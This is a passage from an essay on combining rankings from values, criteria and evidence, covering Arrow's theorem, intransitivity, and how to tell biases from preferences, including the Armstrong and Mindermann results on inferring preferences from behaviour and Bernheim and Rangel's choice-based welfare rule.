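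Combining criteria may still be hard where Arrow's theorem does not apply. Sjoerd Zwart and Maarten Franssen studied the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. They argued in 2007 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to the dimensions of closeness to truth, but used a theorem inspired by Arrow's to argue that there is no good way to combine them.

### Unanimous criteria and irrelevant options

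The Pareto condition, which seems the safest of Arrow's conditions, holds for criteria only when the list of criteria is complete. One job may pay better, be more interesting and be closer to home than another, yet still be the worse choice because it comes with a bullying manager and nobody thought to include the manager as a criterion. Voters who all prefer x to y may each have considered everything they care about, whereas each criterion covers only one aspect of the options. The case for the condition is stronger for moral theories, because if every theory that someone finds credible ranks x above y, she has no moral reason left to prefer y.

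The condition can fail for kinds of evidence even when nothing is missing. Suppose one burglar leaves either a footprint or a fingerprint, each half the time, and never both. A second burglar leaves both 40 percent of the time and otherwise neither. Considered alone, a footprint or a fingerprint points to the first burglar, by 50 percent to 40. But if the police find both, the first burglar is innocent. A rule that ranked suspects by each piece of evidence separately and respected unanimity would pick the wrong man, and this is the sort of interaction that holists have in mind.

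IIA loses most of its support when the rankings don't come from people. Arrow's argument from observability fails because a criterion applies to any option that someone can describe. For example, a job seeker who ranks offers by pay can include one she never received. The argument from misreporting is also weaker, because there are no voters with an interest in the outcome, though the people who measure a criterion such as simplicity might still misreport it.

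The remaining argument for independence of irrelevant alternatives is practical. If the ranking of two options depends on a third, whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result, whether the sources are voters or metrics. This is a reason to choose the list carefully, but it is far from proving that the two options' positions relative to other options carry no information. For someone comparing her own values, those positions may carry some of the little information she has.

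### When one value overrides the others

If a hospital ranks drugs by safety and uses cost only to separate equally safe ones, safety is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Few patients would object to this ranking. A human dictator is objectionable because other people are entitled to a say, a reason that doesn't apply to a criterion like cost.

Whether a value deserves such priority depends on the value. The usual worry is that the hospital would have to sacrifice any amount of its other objectives for the smallest gain in safety. How finely someone divides her values matters too. David Kelsey pointed out in 1986 that a milder form of dictatorship looks strange when the objectives are very narrow. It might be reasonable for safety to prevail over everything else. But if the hospital splits safety into forty separate risks, the theorem implies that one of the forty would prevail over everything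 else, including the other risks, and nobody thinks that the risk of a rash, for example, should have that priority.

A source can also be a dictator without having any special power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and copies whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority, he and his neighbour always outvote the third member, so the committee follows every strict preference he has, and he is a dictator by Arrow's definition. Similarly, if a car's resale value always follows either its reliability or its looks, resale value never loses a majority vote among the three criteria. Such dictators are possible only because some profiles never occur. So anyone who accepts Hurley's argument and narrows the domain should also be slower to object when one value is a dictator.

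Moral theories are different because a person who is unsure which one is right, but lets the same one decide every disagreement, acts as if she were certain of it.

### Values that leave gaps

Arrow required a complete ordering from each source, but people's values often don't provide one. As the philosopher Joseph Raz observed, many parents would think it inconsistent with being a parent to rank their children against sums of money. Other values provide no ranking because they are irrelevant to the choice. Binder suggests that incomplete orderings are more plausible for identities, reasons and values than for criteria or characteristics. This makes sense, since a criterion such as price can rank every car.

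Gaps in a ranking can produce a cycle even under a rule that gives one value absolute priority. Suppose the first value ranks A above B but doesn't rank C, while the second ranks B above C and C above A. The rule follows the first value on A and B and the second on the other two pairs, so it puts A above B, B above C and C above A. When every ranking is complete, a priority rule can't produce a cycle.

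Binder asks what a person can do when each part of her identity, such as being a parent or a musician, gives her a transitive but possibly incomplete ranking. Her first theorem covers three or more options and two or more parts. It imposes four conditions:

- the rule accepts every such profile;
- the overall preference is transitive, though it may have gaps;
- for every pair of options, at least one part decides the matter when all the other parts are silent;
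- if the person prefers x to y, she still does after a change in which no part withdraws its support for x and no silent part turns against it.

Binder proves that the person's overall preferences then match those of one part of her identity, including its gaps. If that part doesn't rank two options, she has no preference between them, even if every other part favours the same one. This is much harder to defend than giving safety priority over cost, because the hospital could at least use cost to break ties.

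Power could be spread more evenly, so that the person prefers x to y whenever one part does and the others have no preference between them. Binder's second theorem shows that with four or more options, this rule can lead to a cycle. For example, a woman might prefer A to B and C to D as a parent, and B to C and D to A as a musician, with neither part having any other preferences. The two parts never disagree about a pair, but overall she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

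Binder restricts the domain to cases where, if one part of a person prefers x to y and some part prefers y to z, at least one part prefers x to z. The parent and musician don't meet this condition, because neither prefers A to C. When the condition is met, the person can prefer x to y whenever some part does and no part prefers y to x. The resulting preferences are transitive, and no part imposes its preferences on the whole, but she may end up with few preferences. The running example meets the condition, but some value models rank each pair of options one way and others rank it the opposite way, so this rule ranks none of the options.

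### Whether one person's ranking must be transitive

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow required a community's preferences to be transitive, when transitivity is a property of individual choice. This objection doesn't apply when the rankings come from one person's values, because the combined ranking is then supposed to be an individual's preference.

The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has C. She should be willing to pay a little each time to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C. After these trades she has C again, but has paid three times.

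In ethics, the leading argument is about what "better" means. According to the philosopher Larry Temkin, transitivity seems undeniable because we think of each option as having a value that depends only on what the option is like, and of the better option as the one with more value. Muñoz argues in *Sources of Transitivity* that this explanation is incomplete. Fixed values guarantee a transitive ranking if they all lie on a single scale, as numbers do. If a value has several parts, whether the ranking is transitive depends on how one compares them. He imagines three philosophers whose scores for depth, elegance and funniness are (10, 0, 1) for Dina, (5, 2, 0) for Ellie and (0, 1, 2) for Fumi. Dina beats Ellie on two dimensions, Ellie beats Fumi on two and Fumi beats Dina on two. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle, even though each philosopher's scores stay the same in every comparison.

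Muñoz does not recommend majority rule for values. He finds it ridiculous to insist that A is better than B overall if A is better in two ways but vastly worse in a third. In his example, adding up the scores gives Dina 11, Ellie 7 and Fumi 3, so the ranking is transitive. But he also discusses a case from Temkin that is harder to dismiss. A homeowner can have no fireplace, a fairly comfortable one for $800 or a very comfortable one for $1,100. The better fireplace seems worth the extra $300, and the cheaper one seems worth $800. Yet $1,100 seems too much to spend on any fireplace, so he prefers none to the better one. His preferences form a cycle even though there are only two criteria and he has paid attention to the margins.

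Each of these judgments is reasonable alone, so the case shows that reasonable comparisons can cycle, but not that the homeowner should accept the cycle. He has to do something about his living room, and once he notices the cycle he has a reason to ask which of the three judgments he trusts least. Muñoz leaves open whether any plausible rule for combining values allows cycles, and reports that almost every philosopher who discusses transitivity accepts it. An overall ranking by a single quantity, such as a ranking of hypotheses by probability, is automatically transitive.

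A weaker requirement is that only strict preferences be transitive, so that A may tie with B and B with C although A is above C. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, some group of sources forms an oligarchy, meaning that the result ranks x above y whenever all of them do, and never ranks x above y if any of them strictly prefers y. An oligarchy of one is a dictator. If a person's oligarchs were honesty, loyalty and prudence, she would have no strict preference whenever two of them disagreed, even though those are the cases where she would most want one.

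The table applies these arguments to each kind of source. The column on ordering covers both the combined ranking and the rankings that go into it.

| Source | Unrestricted domain | Ordering | Pareto condition | IIA | No dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Reasonable unless something limits what they can prefer | Disputed for a community's ranking | Reasonable | Disputed, but discourages misreporting | Reasonable if the domain is wide |
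| One person's values | Reasonable only while she is unsure how they rank the options | Reasonable for the result, but values leave gaps | Reasonable if no value is missing | Weak case | Unnecessary if one value rightly overrides the rest |
| Criteria for products or theories | Reasonable for fit to data, not for simplicity | Reasonable | Reasonable if no criterion is missing | Weak case | Unnecessary if one criterion deserves priority |
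| Kinds of evidence | Doubtful if holism is true | Reasonable if the result orders hypotheses by probability | Fails when pieces of evidence interact | Weak case | Depends on how reliable each kind is |
| Moral theories | Reasonable only while someone is unsure what they imply | Reasonable for the result | Reasonable | Weak case | Reasonable for someone unsure which theory is right |
| Value models | Reasonable, because a model can be wrong | Reasonable for the result, but models may cover only some options | Reasonable if the models leave nothing out | Weak case | Depends on the value behind the model |

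## Telling biases from preferences before combining

Anyone who builds a value model has to infer what a person values from what they choose or say, and people make mistakes. Suppose that M3 in the running example is based on choices someone made late at night while exhausted. If those choices express something she values, M3 belongs in the combination, and pairwise majority returns BCA. But they may show only a *bias*, a feature of her judgment or choice that does not express what she values. In that case, M3 should be excluded, even though it is the lightest of the three models. M1 then outweighs M2 by 5 to 4, and the result is ABC, with A first instead of last.

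So before combining anything, she has to decide whether a conflict between her choices comes from conflicting values, which she should weigh against each other, or from an error, which she should remove. She can't tell which it is from a record of her choices, however long.

### One set of choices, two explanations

Imagine that she makes these four choices:

- from A and B, she chooses A;
- from B and C, she chooses B;
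- from A and C, she chooses C;
- from all three, she chooses A.

No single ordering fits this person's choices, because her choices from pairs form a cycle. She also violates choice consistency, because she chooses A from the full list but not from the shorter list of A and C.

A person might rank A above B and B above C, but be misled when choosing between A and C. For example, the usual description of those two options might make C look better than it is.

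Or perhaps she made the four choices above without any mistake. Suppose she holds the three value models of the cyclic variant, ABC with weight 5, BCA with weight 4 and CAB with weight 2. She always chooses the available option that the models with the greatest total weight rank highest. Her choices then match those four. From pairs, she follows the majority cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. From the full list, she chooses A, which has weight 5 against 4 for B and 2 for C.

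If the misleading description is there every time she chooses between A and C, both explanations predict the same choice from every set, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. But a friend who has to choose between A and C on her behalf should pick A if the first explanation is right and C if the second is.

### How many selves a pattern of choices needs

Economists have found that they can explain almost any pattern of choice with multiple-self models, which treat a person as several selves, each with its own ranking. The strangeness of a pattern is therefore rarely enough to show that it contains errors.

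Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, model a person who applies one of several orderings to each set of options and chooses the option it ranks highest. They proved that with N options, N − 1 orderings are enough to explain any pattern of choices. If b is an option she does not choose from the full list, we can form one ordering for each other option a, with a first and b second. When she chooses a, the ordering headed by a explains her choice. When she chooses b, the set cannot be the full list, so some option x is missing, and b is the highest remaining option in the ordering headed by x.

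Three options therefore need at most two orderings. For the four choices above, taking B as b gives ABC and CBA. The first explains three of the choices, and the second explains why she took C over A. But taking C as b gives ACB and BCA, which fit equally well. In all, four pairs of orderings fit: ABC with BCA, with CAB or with CBA, and ACB with BCA. No option ranks above another in both orderings of all four pairs, so even someone who is sure she has exactly two selves can't say what they agree on.

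Kalai and colleagues regard an explanation as more meaningful when it needs fewer orderings. Most patterns do badly on this test, since the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 orderings can explain tends to zero as the number of options, N, grows. But the number of orderings is a poor guide to whether a choice makes sense. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may have only one motive, to avoid looking greedy, yet explaining his choices among 16 slices takes four orderings. In another of their examples, a diner chooses chicken over steak but orders steak when the menu also lists frogs' legs. That takes two orderings, but it is sensible if he sees frogs' legs as the sign of a good kitchen. The context makes both people's choices understandable, but the method leaves it out, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

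Even finding the smallest number of orderings can be hard. *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2010) shows that deciding whether K orderings suffice is NP-complete when K is two or more, so no known method is fast in every large case.

This model explains too much, even though it could be made stricter by fixing in advance how the selves settle their differences instead of letting people switch between orderings at will. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) reports that such a restriction typically doesn't help. Even a researcher with a fully specified theory of how the selves combine their preferences usually can't derive any testable prediction from it unless she also limits the number of selves. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), reports that under an extra assumption about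 rescaling utilities, an explanation generally needs at most five "reasons" for each "mistake", so few selves are enough to explain a person who is inconsistent only once or twice.

*Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015) reaches a similar result for rules that use only rankings and weights. Its main condition is that a rule that chooses y must still choose y when some weight moves from one ranking to another that places y higher and keeps the other options in the same order. With suitable weights, almost every such rule can produce any pattern of choices.

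Limiting the number of rankings limits what they can explain. Green and Hojman show that with three options, two rankings can explain the compromise effect, the tendency to pick an intermediate option, but can't explain a cycle. The rule follows the heavier ranking whenever the two disagree about a pair, so choices between two options always match that ranking, which can't contain a cycle. If the woman in the example knew that she had only two motives and combined them in this way, she could conclude that at least one of her choices was an error. But she would have to know this from some source other than her choices.

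Researchers disagree about whether the compromise effect is a bias. Psychologists usually call it one, along with the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when the set includes another that is worse in every respect. De Clippel and Eliaz, in *Reason-based choice*, explain both effects as the outcome of bargaining between a person's selves when she has no single criterion for ranking the options.

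Another approach is to accept that many explanations fit and ask what they have in common. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, find all the sets of preferences that could lie behind someone's choices and use them to calculate bounds on how much better or worse off a change makes her. In the example of the four choices, suppose we know that the woman holds the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB and combines them as described earlier, but we don't know the weights. She takes C over A, so ABC must have less than half the total weight. She takes A from the full list, so ABC must have more weight than either of the others, and therefore more than a third. The rankings that put C above A therefore have between half and two thirds of the weight, while those that put A above B could have anything from just over half to nearly all of it.

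### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't be trusted to find the right explanation. Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. That habit would favor the explanation on which she ranks the options ABC and makes one error, because it looks simpler than the one with three value models and weights. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and tries to work out their goals.

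We can describe a person with three objects. A *policy* specifies what she does in every situation. A *reward function* represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a reward function and a planner.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. So behaviour alone can't rule out any hypothesis about what someone wants. More data can't help, because this holds even if the observer knows what that person would do in every possible situation.

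To test whether simplicity can help, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three explanations that nobody would believe:

- she wants nothing at all, and her planner always outputs this policy;
- she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever action has the highest immediate reward;
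- she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever action has the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can compute the policy from any explanation that fits by applying its planner to its reward function. Another short program can turn the policy into each of the three explanations on the list. So each of these three is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

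A further result may be more disturbing, because an account of someone's values and errors that everyone would reject can be about as simple as the most sensible one. Reversing all the values in the sensible account, and making the planner pursue the opposite of the values it receives, produces such an account without changing the behaviour. In the example, the woman who ranks the options ABC and errs once becomes a woman who ranks them CBA and always picks the worst available, except that when offered A and C she mistakenly picks C, the one she prefers.

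These results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann make the mild assumption that the language is reasonable, meaning that it can express operations such as "apply this planner" and "reverse the signs" briefly. They also conjecture, with some supporting arguments, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to contain many details, such as the experimental finding that showing people an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for goods, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

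A wrong answer can have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a machine that doesn't know which reward function it should maximize. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Yet people judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone. One assumption that engineers often use is that people choose better options more often, with random slips. It rules out the reversed explanation, but it treats every systematic error as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method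 that starts from this assumption and then adapts the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. (Armstrong later proposed his own method for synthesising a person's preferences, which a later section covers.)

The theorem shows that we judge what people want using something besides their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, not that we are ignorant of what they want. Anyone who labels a choice a bias should therefore be able to say what else they are relying on.

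### Ranking only what no choice contradicts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) treats a person's choices as the guide to her welfare, without guessing at what lies behind them. It ranks options only where her choices don't conflict. Under its rule, x is better than y for her if she never chooses y when x is available.

"Never" covers different circumstances as well as different sets of options. Someone may choose differently depending on the time of day, the order of a list or which option is the default. To separate such circumstances from features of the options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would still mean the same if someone else did the choosing. A red car is still red if a friend picks it for the buyer, so color is a feature of the car. "Picked by the buyer on an impulse" is a circumstance, because it stops being true once the friend chooses.

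From the four choices, the rule ranks A above B, because she chose A both times she could have had either. It ranks B above C, because she chose C only when B was not available. It does not rank A against C, because she chose C when offered only those two but A from the full list. The resulting relation is not transitive, so it is not an ordering. The rule still identifies A as the best choice from the full list, and it allows either A or C when only those two are available.

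The rule can't produce a cycle if we know what she would choose from each finite set of options. Suppose it placed x above y, y above z, and z above x. If she were offered all three, she couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is, or x because z is. But she has to choose something. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. If we didn't know her choice from the full list, the other three choices would make the rule place A above B, B above C, and C above A.

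Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs of options than theirs overrules some choice. If a rule ranks x above y and theirs doesn't, the person chose y at least once when x was available, so the other rule implies that she should have chosen differently.

Suppose that she chooses by a consistent ranking in each circumstance, and that every set of options could come up in every circumstance. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then ranks x above y exactly when all of these rankings do. This is what Arrow's Pareto condition requires when the circumstances are treated as the sources, and the rule adds no further rankings. If she followed M1 in the morning, M2 in the afternoon and M3 at night, the rule would not rank any option above another, whether M3 had its original ranking or the one in the cyclic variant.

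### The cost of discarding a choice

To get a complete ranking, she could call some of her choices biases and discard them. If she discards her choice of C over A, Bernheim and Rangel's rule returns ABC, because in the choices that remain she never takes C when A is available. Other rankings require her to discard different choices.

| Ranking | Choices to discard | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | C from AC | 1 |
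| ACB | B from BC, C from AC | 2 |
| BCA | A from AB, A from ABC | 2 |
| CAB | B from BC, A from ABC | 2 |
| BAC | A from AB, C from AC, A from ABC | 3 |
| CBA | A from AB, B from BC, A from ABC | 3 |

ABC contradicts the fewest of her choices, so a researcher who believes that errors are rare would probably pick it. But this result depends entirely on her choice from the full list. If she had chosen only from pairs, ABC, BCA and CAB would each have contradicted one choice.

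Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following the majority of someone's choices. First, there is no natural way to count them. Suppose a researcher offers her A and C three times, in slightly different wording, and she takes C every time. The ranking ABC now contradicts three of her choices, while BCA and CAB still contradict two each, although she has revealed little new. Second, she may choose best in a rare circumstance. If she usually misunderstands the options, and a researcher once explains them properly, that one choice may deserve more trust than all the others.

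Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, measure the difference between two rankings by the probability that they disagree about the best option in a randomly drawn set, instead of by counting. They propose applying this measure to people whose choices are irrational. This deals with the repeated question, but someone has to decide how likely each set is. If she will nearly always choose between only A and C, a ranking that gets that choice wrong scores badly.

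Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, make the same kind of judgment explicit. They require that if two bodies of evidence about someone's choices both favour x over y, the combined evidence must too. This requirement and some more technical conditions lead to a scoring method. Each choice from each set has a weight, and an option's score is the sum of the weights of the choices in its favour, each multiplied by how often she makes that choice. Scores always give a complete ranking. If all four choices in the example have equal weight, A scores 2 and B and C score 1 each. But the weights express a prior view about how much each choice matters, which does not come from her choices.

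Bernheim and Rangel would rather discard choices on grounds independent of the ranking they hope to get. They call a choice suspect if there is evidence that the chooser misperceived her options, perhaps because she overlooked one, forgot something relevant or wrongly predicted the consequences. A mistake is a suspect choice that her other choices contradict. Their example is Americans in Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. We don't conclude that these pedestrians want to be run over, because we know they failed to notice the traffic.

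On this view, whether she should discard her choice of C over A depends on how she made it. If a test shows that she misread the description of A, she can discard that choice for that reason, even if doing so makes her ranking less tidy.

Asking her which choice she stands by may not settle the matter because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, a choice between choices is another choice and may conflict with the rest. If she plans on Monday to skip cake but takes it on Friday, asking her on Monday which decision to respect only gets her Monday view again. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related difficulty. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle concerning gambles, the people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

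### Objections to the rule

A single odd choice is enough to stop the rule from ranking two options. If someone has chosen tea over coffee a thousand times and once took coffee by accident, the rule doesn't rank the two unless there is evidence of the accident. Bernheim and Rangel concede that the rule may rank very few options when choices conflict badly, but say that small inconsistencies do little harm. They prove that as someone's choices approach those of a person who maximises a single utility function, the rule's results approach the standard ones. This is more reassuring for an economist studying choices that vary slightly, such as how much to spend on petrol, than for someone with three job offers and two conflicting choices.

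Bernheim argues that we should accept the ambiguity. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016), he considers someone who would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 in return for an object, depending on the circumstances in which she chooses, when there is no reason to distrust any of her choices. He concludes that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, and does not try to narrow this down. He doubts that she has a true preference that her choices express imperfectly, as those who want a single figure usually assume. He thinks people probably combine the many aspects of an experience into an overall judgment only when they need one, for instance to make a choice. If he is right, there may be no fact about which of her conflicting choices was biased.

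An opposite complaint is that the rule trusts people too much. Psychologists have documented so many errors of judgment that a person's choices may seem a poor guide to what is good for her. Bernheim replies by distinguishing direct judgments, about the outcomes someone ultimately cares about, from indirect ones, about the means to them. He imagines Norma, who can choose a red box containing apples or a yellow box containing pears. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Her mistake is about what the box contains, so it gives no reason to doubt her judgment about fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has discredited only indirect judgments like the one about boxes.

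Bernheim's approach also avoids the circular reasoning he finds in other definitions of a mistake. Researchers often define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim instead looks for a false belief about what an option leads to, which one can check without knowing what the chooser prefers.

His reply works well for Norma, because opening the box reveals the error, but less well when someone knows all the facts and still chooses differently at different times. A smoker may decide in the morning to quit and light a cigarette in the evening, fully informed both times. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that neuroscience can sometimes help. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use damages the way the brain predicts rewards when the user sees familiar cues, so choices made around those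 cues are suspect. Without such evidence, they keep both choices and leave the conflict unresolved.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, respecting every informed choice is itself a normative assumption. It rules out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of everything she picks. Most people would accept this assumption, but it does not follow from people's choices.

The rule also gives its strongest rankings when all the choices agree, but choices that agree can still be mistaken. If Norma always misremembers the yellow box, she always takes it, and the rule ranks it above the red one unless someone finds out that she misremembers it.

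### When combining removes error

Combining several judgments can cancel out errors without anyone having to identify them. Condorcet showed how in his 1785 book, with what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose one of two options really is better, and three judges each have a probability of 0.7 of picking it, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. So the majority is right with probability 0.784, compared with 0.7 for any one judge.

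The probability rises to 0.837 with five judges and 0.922 with eleven, and it approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. Giving three judges weights of 5, 4 and 2 makes no difference, because any two of them still outweigh the third.

The theorem applies only when judges are right more often than not. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and adding more judges lowers that probability further.

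It also requires their errors to be independent. If the three judges share a bias completely, so that whenever one is wrong they all are, the majority verdict is the same as each judge's and is right with probability 0.7. A thousand such judges would do no better. If they share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the majority is right with probability 0.742, which is half the improvement they would get from always judging independently.

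The same distinction applies to one person's repeated choices. Glimcher (2022) separates random inconsistency, which arises when the value someone attaches to an option fluctuates, from structured inconsistency, which follows a pattern. Asking again helps with random inconsistency, which would explain why most of the cycles in Arnold Rose's crime test disappeared when he repeated it. But the cycles in May's marriage experiment all ran in the same direction, so asking those students again might well have produced the same result.

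Repetition can therefore separate noise from a stable pattern, but the pattern may be either a bias or a value. If the woman in the example chooses C over A every day for a month, she probably isn't slipping at random, but she may be misreading the same description each time.

The jury theorem also assumes that there is a right answer for the judges to find. This is reasonable when three value models are three attempts to describe one value, and interpreting the Kemeny rule as an estimate of the true ranking relies on the same assumption. The assumption fails when M1 describes her loyalty and M2 her ambition. If these models disagree about a job, both can be correct, and a majority among her values is not evidence about which job is better in the way that a majority of independent witnesses is evidence about who broke a window. Even three models of one value may add little if their builders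 all used her answers to the same badly worded questionnaire, because the models would share any errors the wording caused.

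## Comparing options two at a time and what that costs

IIA requires a rule to compare each pair of options using only how the individual rankings order that pair. A third option then can't affect the comparison, and nobody has to collect whole rankings to compare a single pair. But Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, a rule that satisfies IIA and has no dictator must sometimes give no result, produce a result that isn't an ordering, or contradict a unanimous preference.

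### Rankings along a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found that pairwise majority never cycles on a large class of profiles, the *single-peaked* ones. Suppose housemates are voting on a thermostat setting, and each has a favourite temperature and likes settings less as they move up or down from it. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that every source's ranking falls steadily on both sides of its top option. Equivalently, among any three options on the line, no source ranks the middle one last. A source may rank options on opposite sides of its peak in either order, so a housemate who likes 19 degrees best may prefer 17 to 21 or 21 to 17.

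The running example is single-peaked along the line A, B, C. M1's ranking falls from A to C, M3's falls from C to A, and M2's peaks at B.

Black's result concerns the median. Add up the weights of the sources in the order of their top options along the line, and stop at the option where the total first passes half. In the example, A accounts for 5 out of 11 and B brings the total to 9, so B is the median. If the weights can't split evenly, the median beats every other option:

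- Take any option to the left of the median. Every source whose top option is the median, or lies to its right, prefers the median to that option, and these sources hold more than half the weight.
- The same argument works for any option to the right, using the sources whose top option is the median or lies to its left.

So M2 and M3 put B above A, and M1 and M2 put B above C.

Removing the winner and repeating the process gives the rest of the ordering. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) uses this method in one of its proofs. The remaining options still fit on the line. With B gone, M2's top option is C, so C has weight 6 against 5 for A, and the result is BCA. Each winner beats everything left after it, so majority always produces an ordering on these profiles. The median source can change from one round to the next, so the ordering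 need not match any source's ranking. For example, three equally weighted sources that rank the options ABCD, BCDA and CBAD give BCAD, which matches none of them.

Even splits can produce ties that don't fit into a single ranking. Suppose two models of equal weight rank the options CAB and BCA. Both rankings fit on the line B, C, A, but A ties with B and B ties with C, while both models put C above A. In 1980, Hervé Moulin proposed fixing this by adding a "phantom" source whose ranking fits on the same line and never changes.

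The cyclic variant does not fit on any line, because only the options at the two ends can come last in a single-peaked ranking, and M1 puts C last, M2 puts A last and M3 puts B last. Amartya Sen proposed a weaker test in 1966. Majority still avoids cycles if, among any three options, there is one that no source ranks first, one that no source ranks in the middle, or one that no source ranks last. The variant fails this test too, because each option comes first once, in the middle once and last once.

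### When value models share a line

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, single-peaked profiles arise naturally when everyone cares about the same feature of the options, such as temperature or cost, and disagrees only about how much of it is best. Three value models of how much of her income a person should give away, for example, might well differ only in the amount they rank highest. But if the three models describe her views on pay, interesting work and living near her parents, they share no single feature by which to order job offers.

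Finding that three options fit on a line is weak evidence that the models share a dimension. Three models ranking three options without ties can produce 216 profiles, and 168 of these are single-peaked on some line. Of the other 48, only 12 produce a cycle when any two models outweigh the third. Majority comparisons therefore usually avoid a cycle here even if the models have nothing in common, but a small revision can create one, as when M3 changes from CBA to CAB.

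A Condorcet winner is less likely to exist when there are more options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with 15 voters whose preferences followed a spatial pattern common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three options and 59 percent of the time with fifty. The paper also cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox is probably not widespread. Those studies provide little evidence of how often one person's values cycle.

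Discussion may help people agree on how to order the options along a single line. List, in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, describes single-peakedness as agreement at a "meta-level", since people can agree about what the question is while disagreeing about the answer. Experiments that recorded people's rankings before and after group deliberation are consistent with discussion having this effect, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for more evidence.

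With two dimensions, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose A, B and C are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each source ranks them by how near they are to its ideal point. A source whose ideal is close to A but slightly toward B ranks them ABC. One close to B but slightly toward C ranks them BCA, and one close to C but slightly toward A ranks them CAB. These are the rankings of the cyclic variant. Elkind and colleagues show that one definition of single-peakedness in two dimensions excludes no profile of up to four options.

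List considers a group whose members each rank industrial policies three times, by economic growth, by employment and by ecological sustainability. He proves that even if the members' rankings are single-peaked on each dimension separately, any rule that always returns an ordering and meets the Pareto condition and IIA makes one dimension dominant. If everyone ranks x above y on that dimension, the result also ranks x above y, regardless of their rankings on the other dimensions.

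Such a rule doesn't require any person to be a dictator. The group can take a majority vote on growth, break ties by employment, and break any remaining ties by sustainability. List thinks this is defensible when people agree on which dimension matters most, but notes that they often disagree about priorities at least as much as about the options. For someone combining her own values, the theorem means that getting several models of each value to line up does not settle how to trade one value against another.

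### Allowing intransitive ties

Someone who has to accept every profile can require less of the group ranking than that it be an ordering. Arrow argued in 1963 that transitivity matters because it stops a choice from depending on the path taken to it. In the cyclic variant, majority voting selects B if A first meets C and the winner then meets B, but it selects A if B first meets C and the winner then meets A. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that preventing this takes less than Arrow required, because transitive strict preferences are enough even if ties are not transitive.

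Gibbard's theorem, applied earlier to a person who values honesty, loyalty and prudence, shows that this concession achieves little, because power passes to an oligarchy. Its members prevail when they all agree, and each can veto a strict ranking. Gibbard called these *liberum veto* oligarchies, after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block a decision.

Let M1 and M2 be the oligarchs. In both versions of the running example, they agree only that B is better than C, so the result ranks B above C and ties A with both. M3's ranking does not count, so its switch from CBA to CAB changes nothing. If M3 joins the oligarchy, all three options tie.

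Arrow's proof by decisive groups divides a powerful group in two and shows that one part must have all of the group's power. That step requires ties to be transitive. Without transitive ties, the division can stop at a group of two or more people, each with a veto.

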